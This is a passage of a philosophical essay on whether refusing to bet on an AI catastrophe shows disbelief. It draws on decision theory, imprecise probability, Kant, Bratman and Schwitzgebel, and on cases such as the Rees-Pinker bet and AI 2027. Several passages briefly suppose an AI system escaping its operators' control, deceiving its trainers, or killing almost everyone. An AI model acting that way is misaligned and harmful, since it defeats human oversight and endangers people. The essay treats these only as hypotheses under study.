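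Daniel Steel, another philosopher, proposes to repair the principle by requiring what he calls proportionality, which combines consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it would also count against under the same standard of evidence. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass. Suppose the standard is a mechanism with some evidence behind each main step. The possibility of a pandemic that only advanced AI could stop may well fail that standard, so it would no longer block a pause. The worry that a pause will let careless companies take the lead is harder to dismiss. If the evidence for it is as good as the evidence for the original danger, and the result could be just as bad, then a pause that binds only some companies fails the consistency requirement. A pause that binds everyone might pass,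 and so might safety research, which costs much less.

Steel's repair stops either side from winning by imagining a catastrophe, but it still requires judgment, because people will disagree about whether two bodies of evidence are equally good. Martin Peterson raised a more technical objection in 2006, arguing that the precautionary principle is incompatible with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem replies in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that Peterson's argument fails, and disputes three of its premises.

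Buchak would replace the strong principle with a rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. In one version, a benefit with probability q counts as if its probability were q², so a 90% chance of a gain counts as 81% and a 10% chance as 1%. In the table, someone who follows this version would stop building at full speed once the chance that AI is uncontrollable passed about 13%, and would pause at about 29%. For someone who maximizes expected value, those thresholds are 25% and 50%. Large enough gains could still persuade the more cautious person to take the risk.

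Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ over how much weight to give the worst outcomes. She argues that when we choose for others without knowing their attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. That would favour caution about AI, since a few companies are taking a risk on behalf of everyone else. But Buchak's rule needs probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes focusing on the worst case because bad outcomes matter more from doing so because the probabilities are unclear. The second reason applies to someone whose only estimate is "between 1% and 30%".

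### Betting without a single probability

Lohn explains this kind of ignorance with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one marked with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the others. Between one and four of the six faces therefore have a star. You could put the chance of rolling a star at one in three by assuming that the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen, but your evidence doesn't establish that they do.

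Suppose someone sells tickets that pay $1 if a star comes up. You can safely buy one for up to about 17 cents, because the chance is at least one in six. You can safely sell one for 67 cents or more, because the chance is at most four in six. At any price in between, both buying and selling would be a gamble on faces you haven't seen. The statistician Peter Walley built a theory of probability on this gap between buying and selling prices. De Cooman's *Imprecise probabilities* gives Walley's definition of an event's *lower probability* as the highest rate at which a person is willing to bet on it. The *upper probability* corresponds to the lowest price at which she would sell that bet.

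If someone's credence in an AI disaster ranges from 1% to 30%, she will pay at most 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the disaster happens, and sell it for no less than 30 cents, assuming that she could collect. At prices in between, she will do neither. Tabarrok challenged Silver to accept either side of a bet at his own odds, but that challenge doesn't work on her because she has no single set of odds. Someone with an exact credence always has a side to take, since she can sell at any price that is too high for her to buy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), defenders of ranges see this as a flaw in exact credences, because they think someone who has truly suspended judgment should be free to refuse both sides.

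Many people treat unknown chances differently from known ones. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies that red is less likely than blue. Some experiments suggest that this pattern is rarer than textbooks imply, and how common it is does not show whether it is rational.

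She can't decide from her range alone whether to take a precaution. The earlier measure, which costs 1 and halves the risk of losing 100, reduces her expected loss by only 0.5 if the probability is 1%, which is less than it costs, but by 15 if the probability is 30%. One cautious rule is to judge each option by its lowest expected value anywhere in the range. That value is −30 without the measure and −16 with it (an expected loss of 15 plus the cost of 1), so by this rule she should support the measure.

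Suppose a critic then offers her a bet on disaster in which she stakes 1 to win 4. Its lowest expected value is −0.95, at a probability of 1%. If she takes the opposite side and stakes 4 to win 1, the lowest expected value is −0.5, at 30%. Declining both bets has an expected value of 0, so the rule that led her to support the precaution also leads her to decline them. This calculation treats the bets separately from her other losses, so it doesn't show whether she should buy Cowen's put options, which would also insure her against a crash.

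Bayesians, who think a rational person's credences are exact probabilities, have a standard objection to this. Suppose the critic offers to sell her a ticket for 15 cents, and she declines because it might be worth only 1 cent. Later he offers to buy an identical ticket from her for 20 cents, and she declines because it might be worth 30 cents. If she had accepted both offers, the tickets would have cancelled out and she would have gained 5 cents whatever happened. Someone with an exact credence would have accepted at least one offer, because anyone above 15% should buy and anyone below 20% should sell. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets to argue that credences should be exact.

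If the critic makes both offers at once, she should accept them, because together they gain her 5 cents at every probability in her range. When the offers come separately, philosophers disagree about whether she may refuse both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some decision rules for ranges forbid it, and Elga has acknowledged this in a correction to his paper. Other philosophers hold that refusing both is permissible. She loses no money by refusing, and it may be reasonable to give up 5 cents to avoid betting on a guess.

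Alexander takes the Bayesian side and says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. But that figure depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she treats them as equally likely, she would give human extinction a half when the options are "AI kills everyone" and "it does not", but a third when they are "AI kills everyone", "it does lesser harm" and "it does no harm". Alexander raised much the same objection to people who count the ways an alien visit could go.

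Someone who gives a range of probabilities should still accept some bets. The woman in the example should agree to sell a ticket for 50 cents, which is a bet against disaster at even odds. She should also stake 1 to win 200 on disaster if she could collect and spend the money. Refusing either bet without a practical reason would cast doubt on her range, just as it would on an exact credence. She also needs reasons for where her range ends, because under her cautious rule a higher upper limit would justify more expensive precautions.

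Someone who gives a range of probabilities for disaster could avoid almost every bet by widening the range to 0–100%, but then no evidence could change it. Suppose a new result is twice as likely if disaster is coming as if it is not. A range of 1–30% would rise to about 2–46%. A range of 0–100% would stay the same, because no evidence can move a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1, and every value in between would still be possible. So if she refuses all odds because she knows nothing, she cannot also say that the latest evidence has made her more worried.

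## Believing a claim, acting on it and arguing for it

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant describes a doctor who must treat a patient in danger without knowing what the illness is. The doctor judges from the symptoms that phthisis (tuberculosis) is most likely and treats the patient for that, although he knows that another doctor might reach a sounder conclusion. Kant calls this *pragmatic belief*, a belief that a person is unsure of but still acts on.

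A few lines later, Kant calls betting the usual "touchstone" of whether someone firmly believes what he asserts. A man may state his opinion as if he could not possibly be wrong, until someone proposes a bet. He will risk one ducat (a gold coin), but when the stake rises to ten, he notices for the first time that he might be mistaken. Caplan quoted this passage in Econlib's *Kant on Betting* (2014) and wrote that Kant "just went up a full notch in my eyes".

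Suppose Kant's doctor gives tuberculosis a 40% chance and no other illness more than 20%. If the treatments are equally safe and effective, he should treat the patient for tuberculosis. But he should refuse an even-odds bet on his own diagnosis, because he thinks the patient probably has something else.

*Kant's wager?* (Merle, 2025) sets out the logic of the betting test. If anyone who firmly held a claim would bet on it, then a person who refuses to bet does not firmly hold it. Accepting the bet does not prove firm belief, however, because the person could be bluffing.

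Merle's reasoning and the modern demand to bet both assume that a believer would take the bet. Kant's ducats example shows one way this assumption can fail. Suppose a woman with savings of 100 is 60% sure of something, and each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, which is a standard way to model dislike of risk. She should accept an even-odds bet of 10 and refuse one of 50, though she is equally sure in both cases. Kant's man may have stopped at one ducat because he couldn't comfortably lose ten.

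According to Kant, the larger stake makes the man aware of a doubt he had overlooked. Merle likewise describes betting as a remedy for overconfidence. An offer can reveal the man's doubt to him even if he turns it down, so critics who propose bets may improve a debate without winning any money.

Kant also thought people could have strong beliefs that no bet could test. He said he would stake everything on there being life on at least one of the planets we can see, if any experience could settle the question. A worrier who says she would bet on extinction if she could collect is making the same sort of offer, and although she may mean it, she risks nothing by saying so.

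### Belief and acceptance

Many philosophers would now say that the doctor *accepts* the diagnosis. L. Jonathan Cohen developed the distinction between belief and acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, you believe a claim if you are disposed to feel that it is true when you consider it. You accept it if you have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not you feel it is true.

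People cannot choose their beliefs in the way they choose their premises. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, observes that he can't simply decide to believe that the Blue Jays will win the pennant, but he can decide to accept something. In one of his examples, the captain of a football defence has to guess the other team's next play. He thinks a run through the middle is most likely, so he accepts that it is coming and positions his players for it, although he doesn't feel sure.

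Belief also comes in degrees, whereas Cohen treats acceptance as all or nothing. The captain might be 60% confident that a run is coming, but he either plans on it or he doesn't.

Some philosophers dispute that belief is a matter of feeling. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, report Leslie Stevenson's objection that a widower may feel that his wife is in the house although he knows she is dead. Alston counts the feeling as one of several marks of belief. A believer will also tend to say yes when asked whether the claim is true, to be surprised if it turns out false, and to act on it. Someone who merely accepts the claim will do most of the same things, so it is hard to tell from her everyday conduct which attitude she has.

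Bas van Fraassen uses "acceptance" in a related sense for scientific theories. According to Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, van Fraassen thinks a scientist can accept a theory without believing in the unobservable things it describes. On this view, the scientist accepts the theory by believing that it is right about everything observable and committing to work with it.

### Why a premise for planning need not carry over to a bet

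Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that people can reasonably take something for granted in one context and not in another. In one of his examples, a man has to decide whether to do a major construction project all at once or in two parts. Each contractor can give him only a range of possible costs. Since he isn't sure he can afford the whole project, to be safe he assumes that every bill will be at the top of its range. But if someone offered him a bet on the actual total, with the prize going to the closer guess, he would not make that assumption.

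Suppose the man is hiring five contractors, each of whom will charge between $8,000 and $12,000, most likely about $10,000. He budgets for a total of $60,000 and splits the project if he has only $55,000, but in the bet he guesses about $50,000. If each contractor independently has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the top of the range, the chance that all five will do so is one in 100,000. He is almost certain he won't have to pay $60,000, but budgeting for it can be sensible if running out of money would ruin him and splitting the project costs little.

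Suppose a critic hears him say "the plumber will charge twelve thousand" and challenges him to bet on it at even odds. If he declines, the critic would be wrong to call him insincere, because he was only assuming that price for a budget and never thought it likely.

Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence in the courtroom but not at brunch with her friends. According to Soter, the main writers on acceptance agree that people can choose to accept a claim, can have practical or moral reasons for doing so, and need no particular confidence in it. If a friend offered the lawyer a bet on whether her client was actually innocent, she would go by the evidence.

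Betting on an AI risk has different stakes from guarding against it. An engineer who designs safeguards for a powerful AI system might assume that the system will try to escape its operators' control. If he is wrong, the company has wasted some money on safeguards, but if he wrongly assumes that it won't, people could die. In an even-odds bet on whether the system will try to escape, he would lose the same amount whichever way he was wrong. He therefore has good reason to keep the assumption when he designs the safeguards and to drop it when someone offers him the bet.

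Not everyone who turns down a bet can give this explanation. Bratman insists that acceptance is neither mere supposition nor pretence. If the engineer says he is assuming the worst and then leaves out the safeguards, he hasn't accepted the assumption. And someone who says "I believe AI will kill us all" has reported a belief, so she can't claim, when a critic offers her a bet, that it was only a premise for planning.

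### "How likely is it?" and "Should we act?"

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without judging what is at stake. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison takes stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

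Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Other people can then combine those probabilities with what they stand to gain or lose. For example, before declaring a batch of vaccine safe, a scientist would need to know whether it was meant for children or for animals. If she instead gives the probability that it is contaminated, each user can decide whether that is low enough.

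Suppose a government asks an expert whether a new AI system could escape human control, and she thinks there is a 5% chance. The government is considering a safeguard with an action threshold of 2%. On Rudner's view, she can reasonably accept, for the purpose of advising on this safeguard, that the system is dangerous. On Jeffrey's view, she should say "5%" and let the government compare that figure with the threshold. If the safeguard becomes so expensive that its threshold rises to 10%, it is no longer worthwhile. Her answer of 5% is still correct, but an expert who had said "dangerous" would have to reconsider. A critic could also use the 5% figure, but not the word "dangerous", to set the odds for a fair bet.

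Rudner had foreseen a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability of 5% is still accepting a hypothesis, that the probability is 5%, and must decide whether her evidence is good enough for that. A follower of Jeffrey can answer that she is only reporting how confident she is. This seems right for someone with a definite credence, but it is less convincing for an expert who has only a range in mind, such as 1% to 30%. If a committee presses her for one figure, she may choose a high one because she thinks understating the danger would be the worse mistake. Her figure then partly reflects her opinion about what the government should do. She can avoid this by giving the whole range.

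Courts already ask jurors to separate what they believe from how they vote. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit if the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Cohen asks whether a verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. If it declares what they accept, this juror can honestly vote "not guilty" and still refuse an even-odds bet that the defendant is innocent.

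### Defending a view without believing it

Advocates add a further complication because they try to change other people's minds as well as making their own decisions. Alston describes a philosopher who weighs the arguments about free will and concludes that they favour the libertarian view, on which people make free choices that prior causes do not determine. She is too impressed by the opposing arguments to feel sure, but she still announces the view as her position, defends it against objections and works out what follows from it.

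Will Fleisher argued in 2018 that researchers can rationally *endorse* a theory, committing themselves to it in their work and arguing for it, without believing it. Research tends to go better when different people pursue different ideas, and a new idea may need someone to argue for it before there is much evidence. A safety researcher who gives only a 15% chance to the hypothesis that AI models will learn to deceive the people who train them might still spend years on it because too few people are studying it. She would be right to continue this work and to refuse an even-odds bet on the hypothesis.

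Zach Barnett considers a philosopher who knows that equally able colleagues reject her view. Their disagreement gives her reason to be less confident in it, perhaps so much less that she shouldn't believe it. Barnett suggests she can still defend the view sincerely if it seems right to her when she sets their disagreement aside. Other people can benefit if she does. Suppose five people vote on the answer to a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they think independently, the majority will be right about 68% of the time, compared with 60% if four of them copy the fifth.

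Something similar can happen with estimates of AI risk. A researcher's own reasoning might lead her to put the risk of catastrophe at 40%. She knows that many well-informed people put it at 1%, so she takes their views into account and settles on 10%. In a debate she should explain the reasoning that led her to 40%, since that is what she has to contribute. If she bets, she should use 10%. But she needs to tell her listeners that 10% is her final estimate. Otherwise they will naturally assume it is 40%, and a critic who sees her turn down a bet at those odds will have good reason to complain.

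Alexandra Plakias defends philosophers who publish arguments for conclusions they do not believe. She finds nothing intrinsically wrong with the practice and no convincing case that it does harm. Readers of a philosophy journal can usually examine the argument for themselves, and its quality does not depend on whether the author believes the conclusion.

By contrast, when an AI researcher warns a television audience that everyone could die, most viewers cannot check her argument. They rely on her expertise and take her alarm as evidence. If she privately puts the chance at one in a million and lets them think it is substantial, she has misled them, even if she says nothing false.

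An advocate therefore doesn't always have to tell her audience how likely she thinks her claim is to be true. A lawyer doesn't have to tell the jury, because everyone in the courtroom knows what her job is. But someone who asks the public to trust her judgment should at least say roughly how likely she thinks the harm is when people ask, and correct them if they have plainly misunderstood her. Cohen asks whether listeners should presume that assertions express what speakers believe or what they accept. Most listeners outside a courtroom or a seminar presume belief, so a speaker who is only making a case needs to tell them that she is.

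Cohen thought that organizations can accept claims but can't believe them, because organizations have no feelings. On his view, a campaign group that declares AI an emergency has adopted a policy, and a critic who wants to know what anyone believes must ask its members individually. Gilbert and Pilchman reply that Cohen based his account of belief on individual people, and that it may not apply to groups.

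### Whether acceptance is more than credence and stakes

Paglieri doubts that we need a separate attitude of acceptance to explain Bratman's examples. The man with the construction project believes that very high bills are unlikely but possible. He also believes they would put him in deep financial trouble, which he wants to avoid. These beliefs and this desire are enough to explain his cautious budget.

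Paglieri explains another of Bratman's examples in the same way. A man's close friend is accused of a terrible crime, and the evidence is strong. The man takes his friend's innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, but wouldn't if he were on the jury. According to Paglieri, the man can hold the same opinion of the evidence in both situations and still act differently, because he wants to be loyal as a host and to reach the truth as a juror.

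In decision theory, acceptance would then reduce to credences plus utilities, which are the values a person places on the possible outcomes. This is simpler than Bratman's account and probably enough for most decisions about precautions. But it doesn't help people who treat a refusal to bet as proof of disbelief. If the man budgets for $60,000 because he risks bankruptcy, he guesses $50,000 in the bet because the bet carries no such risk.

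Acceptance still depends partly on credence, so a campaigner can't avoid discussing how likely AI is to kill everyone by saying only that she accepts that it will. Paglieri points out that the man's caution would make no sense if he thought high bills were impossible. Likewise, a campaigner's demand for an expensive precaution would make no sense if she thought the disaster was impossible, so a critic can reasonably ask for her credence.

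Paglieri reserves "acceptance" for a disposition to act on a claim if certain conditions hold. The man in the example is disposed to plan for high bills if he might otherwise go bankrupt, and the bet doesn't meet that condition. Paglieri describes belief, by contrast, as a readiness to act on a claim under any conditions. That seems too demanding, because Kant's man will risk one ducat on his opinion but not ten, and it would be odd to conclude that he doesn't believe it at all.

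### When people act against their own judgment

Many people think that someone's actions show what she really believes, whatever she says. Cowen's argument about the worriers' investments depends on this idea. Some philosophers define belief in terms of action. Ruth Marcus, for instance, held that to believe something is to act as if it were true in the right sorts of circumstances.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel tests this idea on people whose conduct doesn't match what they sincerely say. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she is surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment. Kaipeng agrees with the Stoics that death is not bad, but he trembles on the battlefield. Ben reads that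 the bridge on his route to work will be closed for a month, but the next morning he drives towards it.

Philosophers disagree about what people believe when their considered judgment and their conduct conflict. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that considered judgment determines belief, so they would say that Juliet believes in racial equality. Gendler calls her habitual reactions *aliefs*. David Hunter's approach, which is closest to Cowen's, implies that her conduct shows she does not believe in equality. Darrell Rowbottom's approach implies that her belief switches back and forth, and Brie Gertler's implies that she holds both beliefs at once.

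Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet's case lies in between, so it isn't quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he had compared believing something to having a personality trait. A hot-tempered person tends to get angry at small provocations and takes a long time to cool off. Someone may have only some of the tendencies that make up a trait or a belief. If a woman is scrupulously honest about everything except her dating life, it is most accurate to describe when she tells the truth and when she doesn't, rather than simply call her honest or dishonest.

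Some people who warn about AI may act in ways that only partly fit their forecasts. Suppose a man says that AI will almost certainly kill everyone within ten years. He argues for this in good faith and loses sleep over it, but he also puts as much as he can into his pension and refuses a prepaid bet on generous terms. Both a critic who says he doesn't believe his forecast and a friend who says he obviously does are ignoring some of this evidence.

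Schwitzgebel adds that a simple answer can be good enough for some purposes. You can say Juliet believes in racial equality if you want to know which side she will take in a debate, but if a black student is deciding whether to take her class, it is fairer to say she doesn't. A financial adviser might likewise treat the man with the pension as someone who expects to grow old, while a committee studying AI risk should judge his forecast by the reasons he gives for it.

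Some mismatches between what people say and what they do are not evidence about what they believe. Schwitzgebel takes an example from Gilbert Ryle, in which a skater believes that the ice is dangerously thin. He would normally warn other skaters, but his silence is little evidence against his belief if the sun is in his eyes and he can't see them. Someone worried about AI risk has a similarly good excuse for not betting if she could never collect her winnings. But Schwitzgebel says there must be a limit to such excuses, since with enough of them we could credit anyone with any belief.

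His account also makes it less clear what a credence is. He says a single number is often a poor measure of someone's belief, because people can have some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lack others. A person might say the risk is 10%, bet as if it were 3% and feel as calm as if it were zero. A critic can learn something about her from the bet, but would need an argument for treating 3% as her true opinion and disregarding what she says and feels.

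Part of the mismatch may arise because people's feelings change more slowly than their beliefs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, wrote in 2023 that the arguments had persuaded him intellectually years before he felt any fear. He became more worried when much better chatbots arrived, even though he had expected such progress. He compares himself to young men who go to war knowing that some of their friends will die but don't take it in until they reach the trenches. Their cheerfulness when they left wouldn't show that they expected everyone to survive.

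Carlsmith thinks this delay also distorted one of his published estimates. He had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced systems by then at 65%. Together, these figures implied a risk of only about 8% if people built such systems. When he imagined facing a machine that could outthink humanity, he realized he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he decided that 5% had been too low.

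A bettor could lose money through the same mistake. In a version of Carlsmith's example, a woman thinks that if a certain powerful model appears, the chance of disaster will be 20%. She agrees to sell a ticket for $30 if the model appears. The ticket pays $100 if disaster occurs. When the model appears and she sees what it can do, her credence jumps to 50%. She now has to sell the ticket for $30, although she values it at $50. If she could have predicted her reaction, and had reason to trust it, she should have asked for a higher price at the start.

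Carlsmith doesn't recommend ignoring gut feelings, because people sometimes sense a flaw in an argument before they can put it into words. He thinks anyone who claims to believe something but doesn't feel or act as if it were true should ask why. An offer to bet is a good occasion to ask, as it was for Kant's man with the ducats. A worrier who doesn't want to bet at her own stated odds may realize that she had been overstating the risk or had never thought through what it meant for her savings.

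## Conditional warnings and scenarios heard as forecasts

Someone worried about AI risk can reasonably refuse to bet at the odds she has stated. Her estimate may apply only if nobody acts on her warning, whereas an ordinary bet on disaster still stands if people do act.

### How a 30% warning becomes a 7.6% forecast

Suppose a researcher says that AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if governments take no protective action. She thinks that good safeguards would reduce the chance to 2%, and that governments are 80% likely to require them. The 30% and the 2% are conditional probabilities. Her unconditional probability is their average, weighted by how likely each condition is:

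P(disaster) = P(action) × P(disaster if action) + P(no action) × P(disaster if no action)

= 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076.

So all things considered she gives disaster a 7.6% chance, and nearly four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that governments do nothing.

Suppose a critic offers her a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if there is a disaster. The ticket breaks even if the chance of disaster is 10%. Even if she were sure of collecting, it would be worth only $7.60 to her, so she should refuse it. A critic who remembers only the 30% will think she turned down something worth $30 and conclude that she never meant the figure.

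Her warning can also change what the ticket is worth. Suppose that before she spoke, governments were only 20% likely to act. Her unconditional probability of disaster was 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.30, or 24.4%, and $10 was a good price. If she buys the ticket and then persuades governments to act, the chance of disaster falls to 2% and she will almost certainly lose her money, so anyone who judges her by her winnings will count her success against her.

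The critic still has a fair complaint if the researcher leaves out the condition. If she says "30%" on television without the condition and "7.6%" when someone proposes a bet, her listeners can reasonably think she has changed her estimate.

### Calling off the bet

The two sides can solve this problem by making the bet conditional too. In a called-off bet, she pays $10 for the same ticket, but the critic refunds her if governments adopt the safeguards. Only the case without safeguards matters, and there she values the ticket at $30. Her expected gain is 0.2 × ($30 − $10), or $4, so she should buy it. If she refuses these terms without a practical reason, her refusal is evidence that she doesn't believe her 30% figure. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets of this kind to define conditional probability.

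A prepaid bet can have the same clause. The sceptic gives her $100 now. She returns the $100 if governments adopt the safeguards by an agreed date, and pays back a larger sum if they don't and the world survives. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the world won't survive without the safeguards, she should be willing to promise up to about $143, leaving interest aside, since 143 × 0.7 is roughly 100.

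A called-off bet tests a conditional forecast only if the condition is met. If governments act, which she estimates is 80% likely, both sides get their money back and learn nothing about the 30%. The two sides also have to agree in advance on what counts as action, because each could interpret a weak law in its own favor.

A subtler problem arises when governments respond to evidence. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, meaning it would cause a disaster 60% of the time without safeguards, and a 50% chance that it is harmless. If governments decided to do nothing whatever the evidence, the risk would be 30%. But she expects alarming incidents to prompt them to act, so she thinks they are 95% likely to act if AI is dangerous and 65% likely if it is harmless. The overall chance that they act is still 80%. If they don't act, it is probably because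 nothing alarming happened, and the chance that AI is dangerous is then only 0.025 / 0.2, or 12.5%. The chance of disaster is then 7.5%, so she should refuse even the called-off ticket at $10. She can consistently say that a policy of doing nothing would carry a 30% risk, because the bet covers only the circumstances in which governments would in fact do nothing.

### Prophets who hope to be wrong

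In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is angry. Several twentieth-century philosophers thought a prophet in his position should be delighted.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that when technology threatens humanity's existence, people should give predictions of doom more weight than predictions of bliss, which is close to maximin. He added that people who prophesy doom do so to prevent it, and that it would be most unjust to mock them later if things turned out well, because their warnings may be the reason.

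Günther Anders, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, said he and his allies differed from earlier prophets of the apocalypse because they wanted to be wrong. In his version of the flood story, Noah is tired of warning people who ignore him, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes into the street. When his neighbours ask who has died, he tells them they have, and that it happened tomorrow. He is mourning them early because nobody will be left to do it afterwards. That evening a carpenter and a roofer come to help him build the ark, so that his story may prove false.

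The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy developed these ideas in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002; roughly, "for an enlightened doomsaying"). He thinks people often know about a coming catastrophe but don't believe in it until it happens. He proposes treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future so that people take it seriously enough to prevent it. But if they prevent it, it was never fixed, and anyone who knows that the prediction is meant to prompt prevention has a reason to doubt it. Dupuy tries to avoid this problem by leaving the future slightly undetermined, with a small chance that the catastrophe happens despite everyone's efforts.

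A prophet who follows Dupuy's advice announces flatly that the disaster will come, so a critic may take him at his word and demand that he bet on it. Someone who warns of a 30% chance of disaster unless we act can hope to prompt the same action without making a prediction that she is trying to make false. Her warning may move people less than Noah's mourning clothes, but she can defend it when someone asks for odds.

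Jonas's defence also needs a check, because a prophet whose disaster fails to arrive can always say that people listened. Companies and governments spent years fixing software for the millennium bug, which might have caused failures on 1 January 2000, and little went wrong. Sceptics point out that some countries which did much less, such as Italy and South Korea, had few problems either. Comparing these countries with those that prepared gives some evidence of what would have happened without the preparation, which the good outcome in the prepared countries can't provide by itself. Nobody could make the same comparison for a disaster that would kill people everywhere.

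### The bet that Martin Rees hoped to lose

The astronomer Martin Rees bet on a disaster he wanted to prevent. On the Long Bets website, he predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. "Bioerror" meant an accident with effects like those of an attack, and casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for a stake of $400. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article the two men wrote together, Rees (2021) says he "fervently hoped to lose" the bet.

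Covid-19 killed far more than a million people in 2020, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts thought it had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed to wait for better evidence. In June 2021 *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready*, a column in The Star, declared it "already clear" that Rees had won.

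The science writer Matt Ridley reported in December 2024 that Rees and Pinker had since agreed on a rule for settling their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of that year, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The rule came from a forecasting question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved "No", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

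Shortly before the bet's deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he would put the probability of a lab leak at 0.6, so he was about to win a bet against an event he thought had probably happened. Pinker (2024) explains in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that a scientist should keep adjusting his credence as evidence comes in, whereas a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline. He calls the original terms "too-vague-to-settle" and accepts that winning doesn't resolve the scientific question.

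Rees's example helps those who demand bets, because it shows that a person can stake money on a disaster and still want to prevent it. But his acceptance is weak evidence of how likely he thought the disaster was. Long Bets allows only even odds, and Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that the winnings go to the winner's chosen charity. A bettor who cared only about the expected payment would need a credence above 50%. Someone who also wanted to publicize the danger might accept with a lower credence, since losing meant only a $400 donation to a charity of Pinker's choice. The terms also had no clause for calling off the bet, so Rees would have lost if governments had made every dangerous laboratory safe in 2018, even though that was what he wanted.

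### How a scenario becomes a forecast

Rees has also seen other people make his warning sound more certain. He called his 2003 book *Our Final Century?*, but his British publisher removed the question mark and his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. In a lecture printed by the New Statesman (2014), he recalled that "I didn't think we'd wipe ourselves out", though he did think we would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. The National later ran the headline *Coronavirus recipe for instability says futurist who predicted extinction event*, crediting him with a prediction he had declined to make, an error for which his publishers share the blame.

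Authors are often partly responsible when their scenarios are heard as forecasts. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich presented three stories about famine and war as scenarios and said that none would come true exactly as written. Critics have often counted them as failed predictions. In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, called the use of scenarios its biggest tactical error. But the book also opened with an unconditional forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone began. No famine on that scale occurred. Ehrlich couldn't attribute this to people acting on his warning, because he had said that action would come too late.

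Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London were more careful. In March 2020 they estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people didn't change their behaviour, a scenario they called unlikely. The same report gave much lower figures for strict controls. Britain locked down a week later, and Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000. Some commentators reported this as a retreat from half a million, although the two figures were for different conditions. The lower figure can fairly count against him, because Britain did lock down and more than 40,000 people there had died by the summer.

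*AI 2027* is a more complicated case from the AI debate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass humans. The story has two endings. In one, companies and governments keep racing, and an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. In the other, the leading American company slows down and people survive.

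*AI 2027* describes itself as a scenario and as a best guess at what such a future might look like. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. He acknowledged a trade-off, because vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones are more useful for thinking things through. Adding detail can make a story much less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of being right, so its author can expect each step to follow and still expect the story as a whole to be wrong.

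The date was a best guess in a similarly weak sense. It was roughly the authors' *modal* year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human experts at nearly all mental work. A modal year is the single most likely one, and it can be much earlier than the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her modal year is 2027, but she thinks there is only a 28% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of it, and her median falls in 2029. She should refuse an even-odds bet on AGI by the end of 2027, even though she considers 2027 the most likely year.

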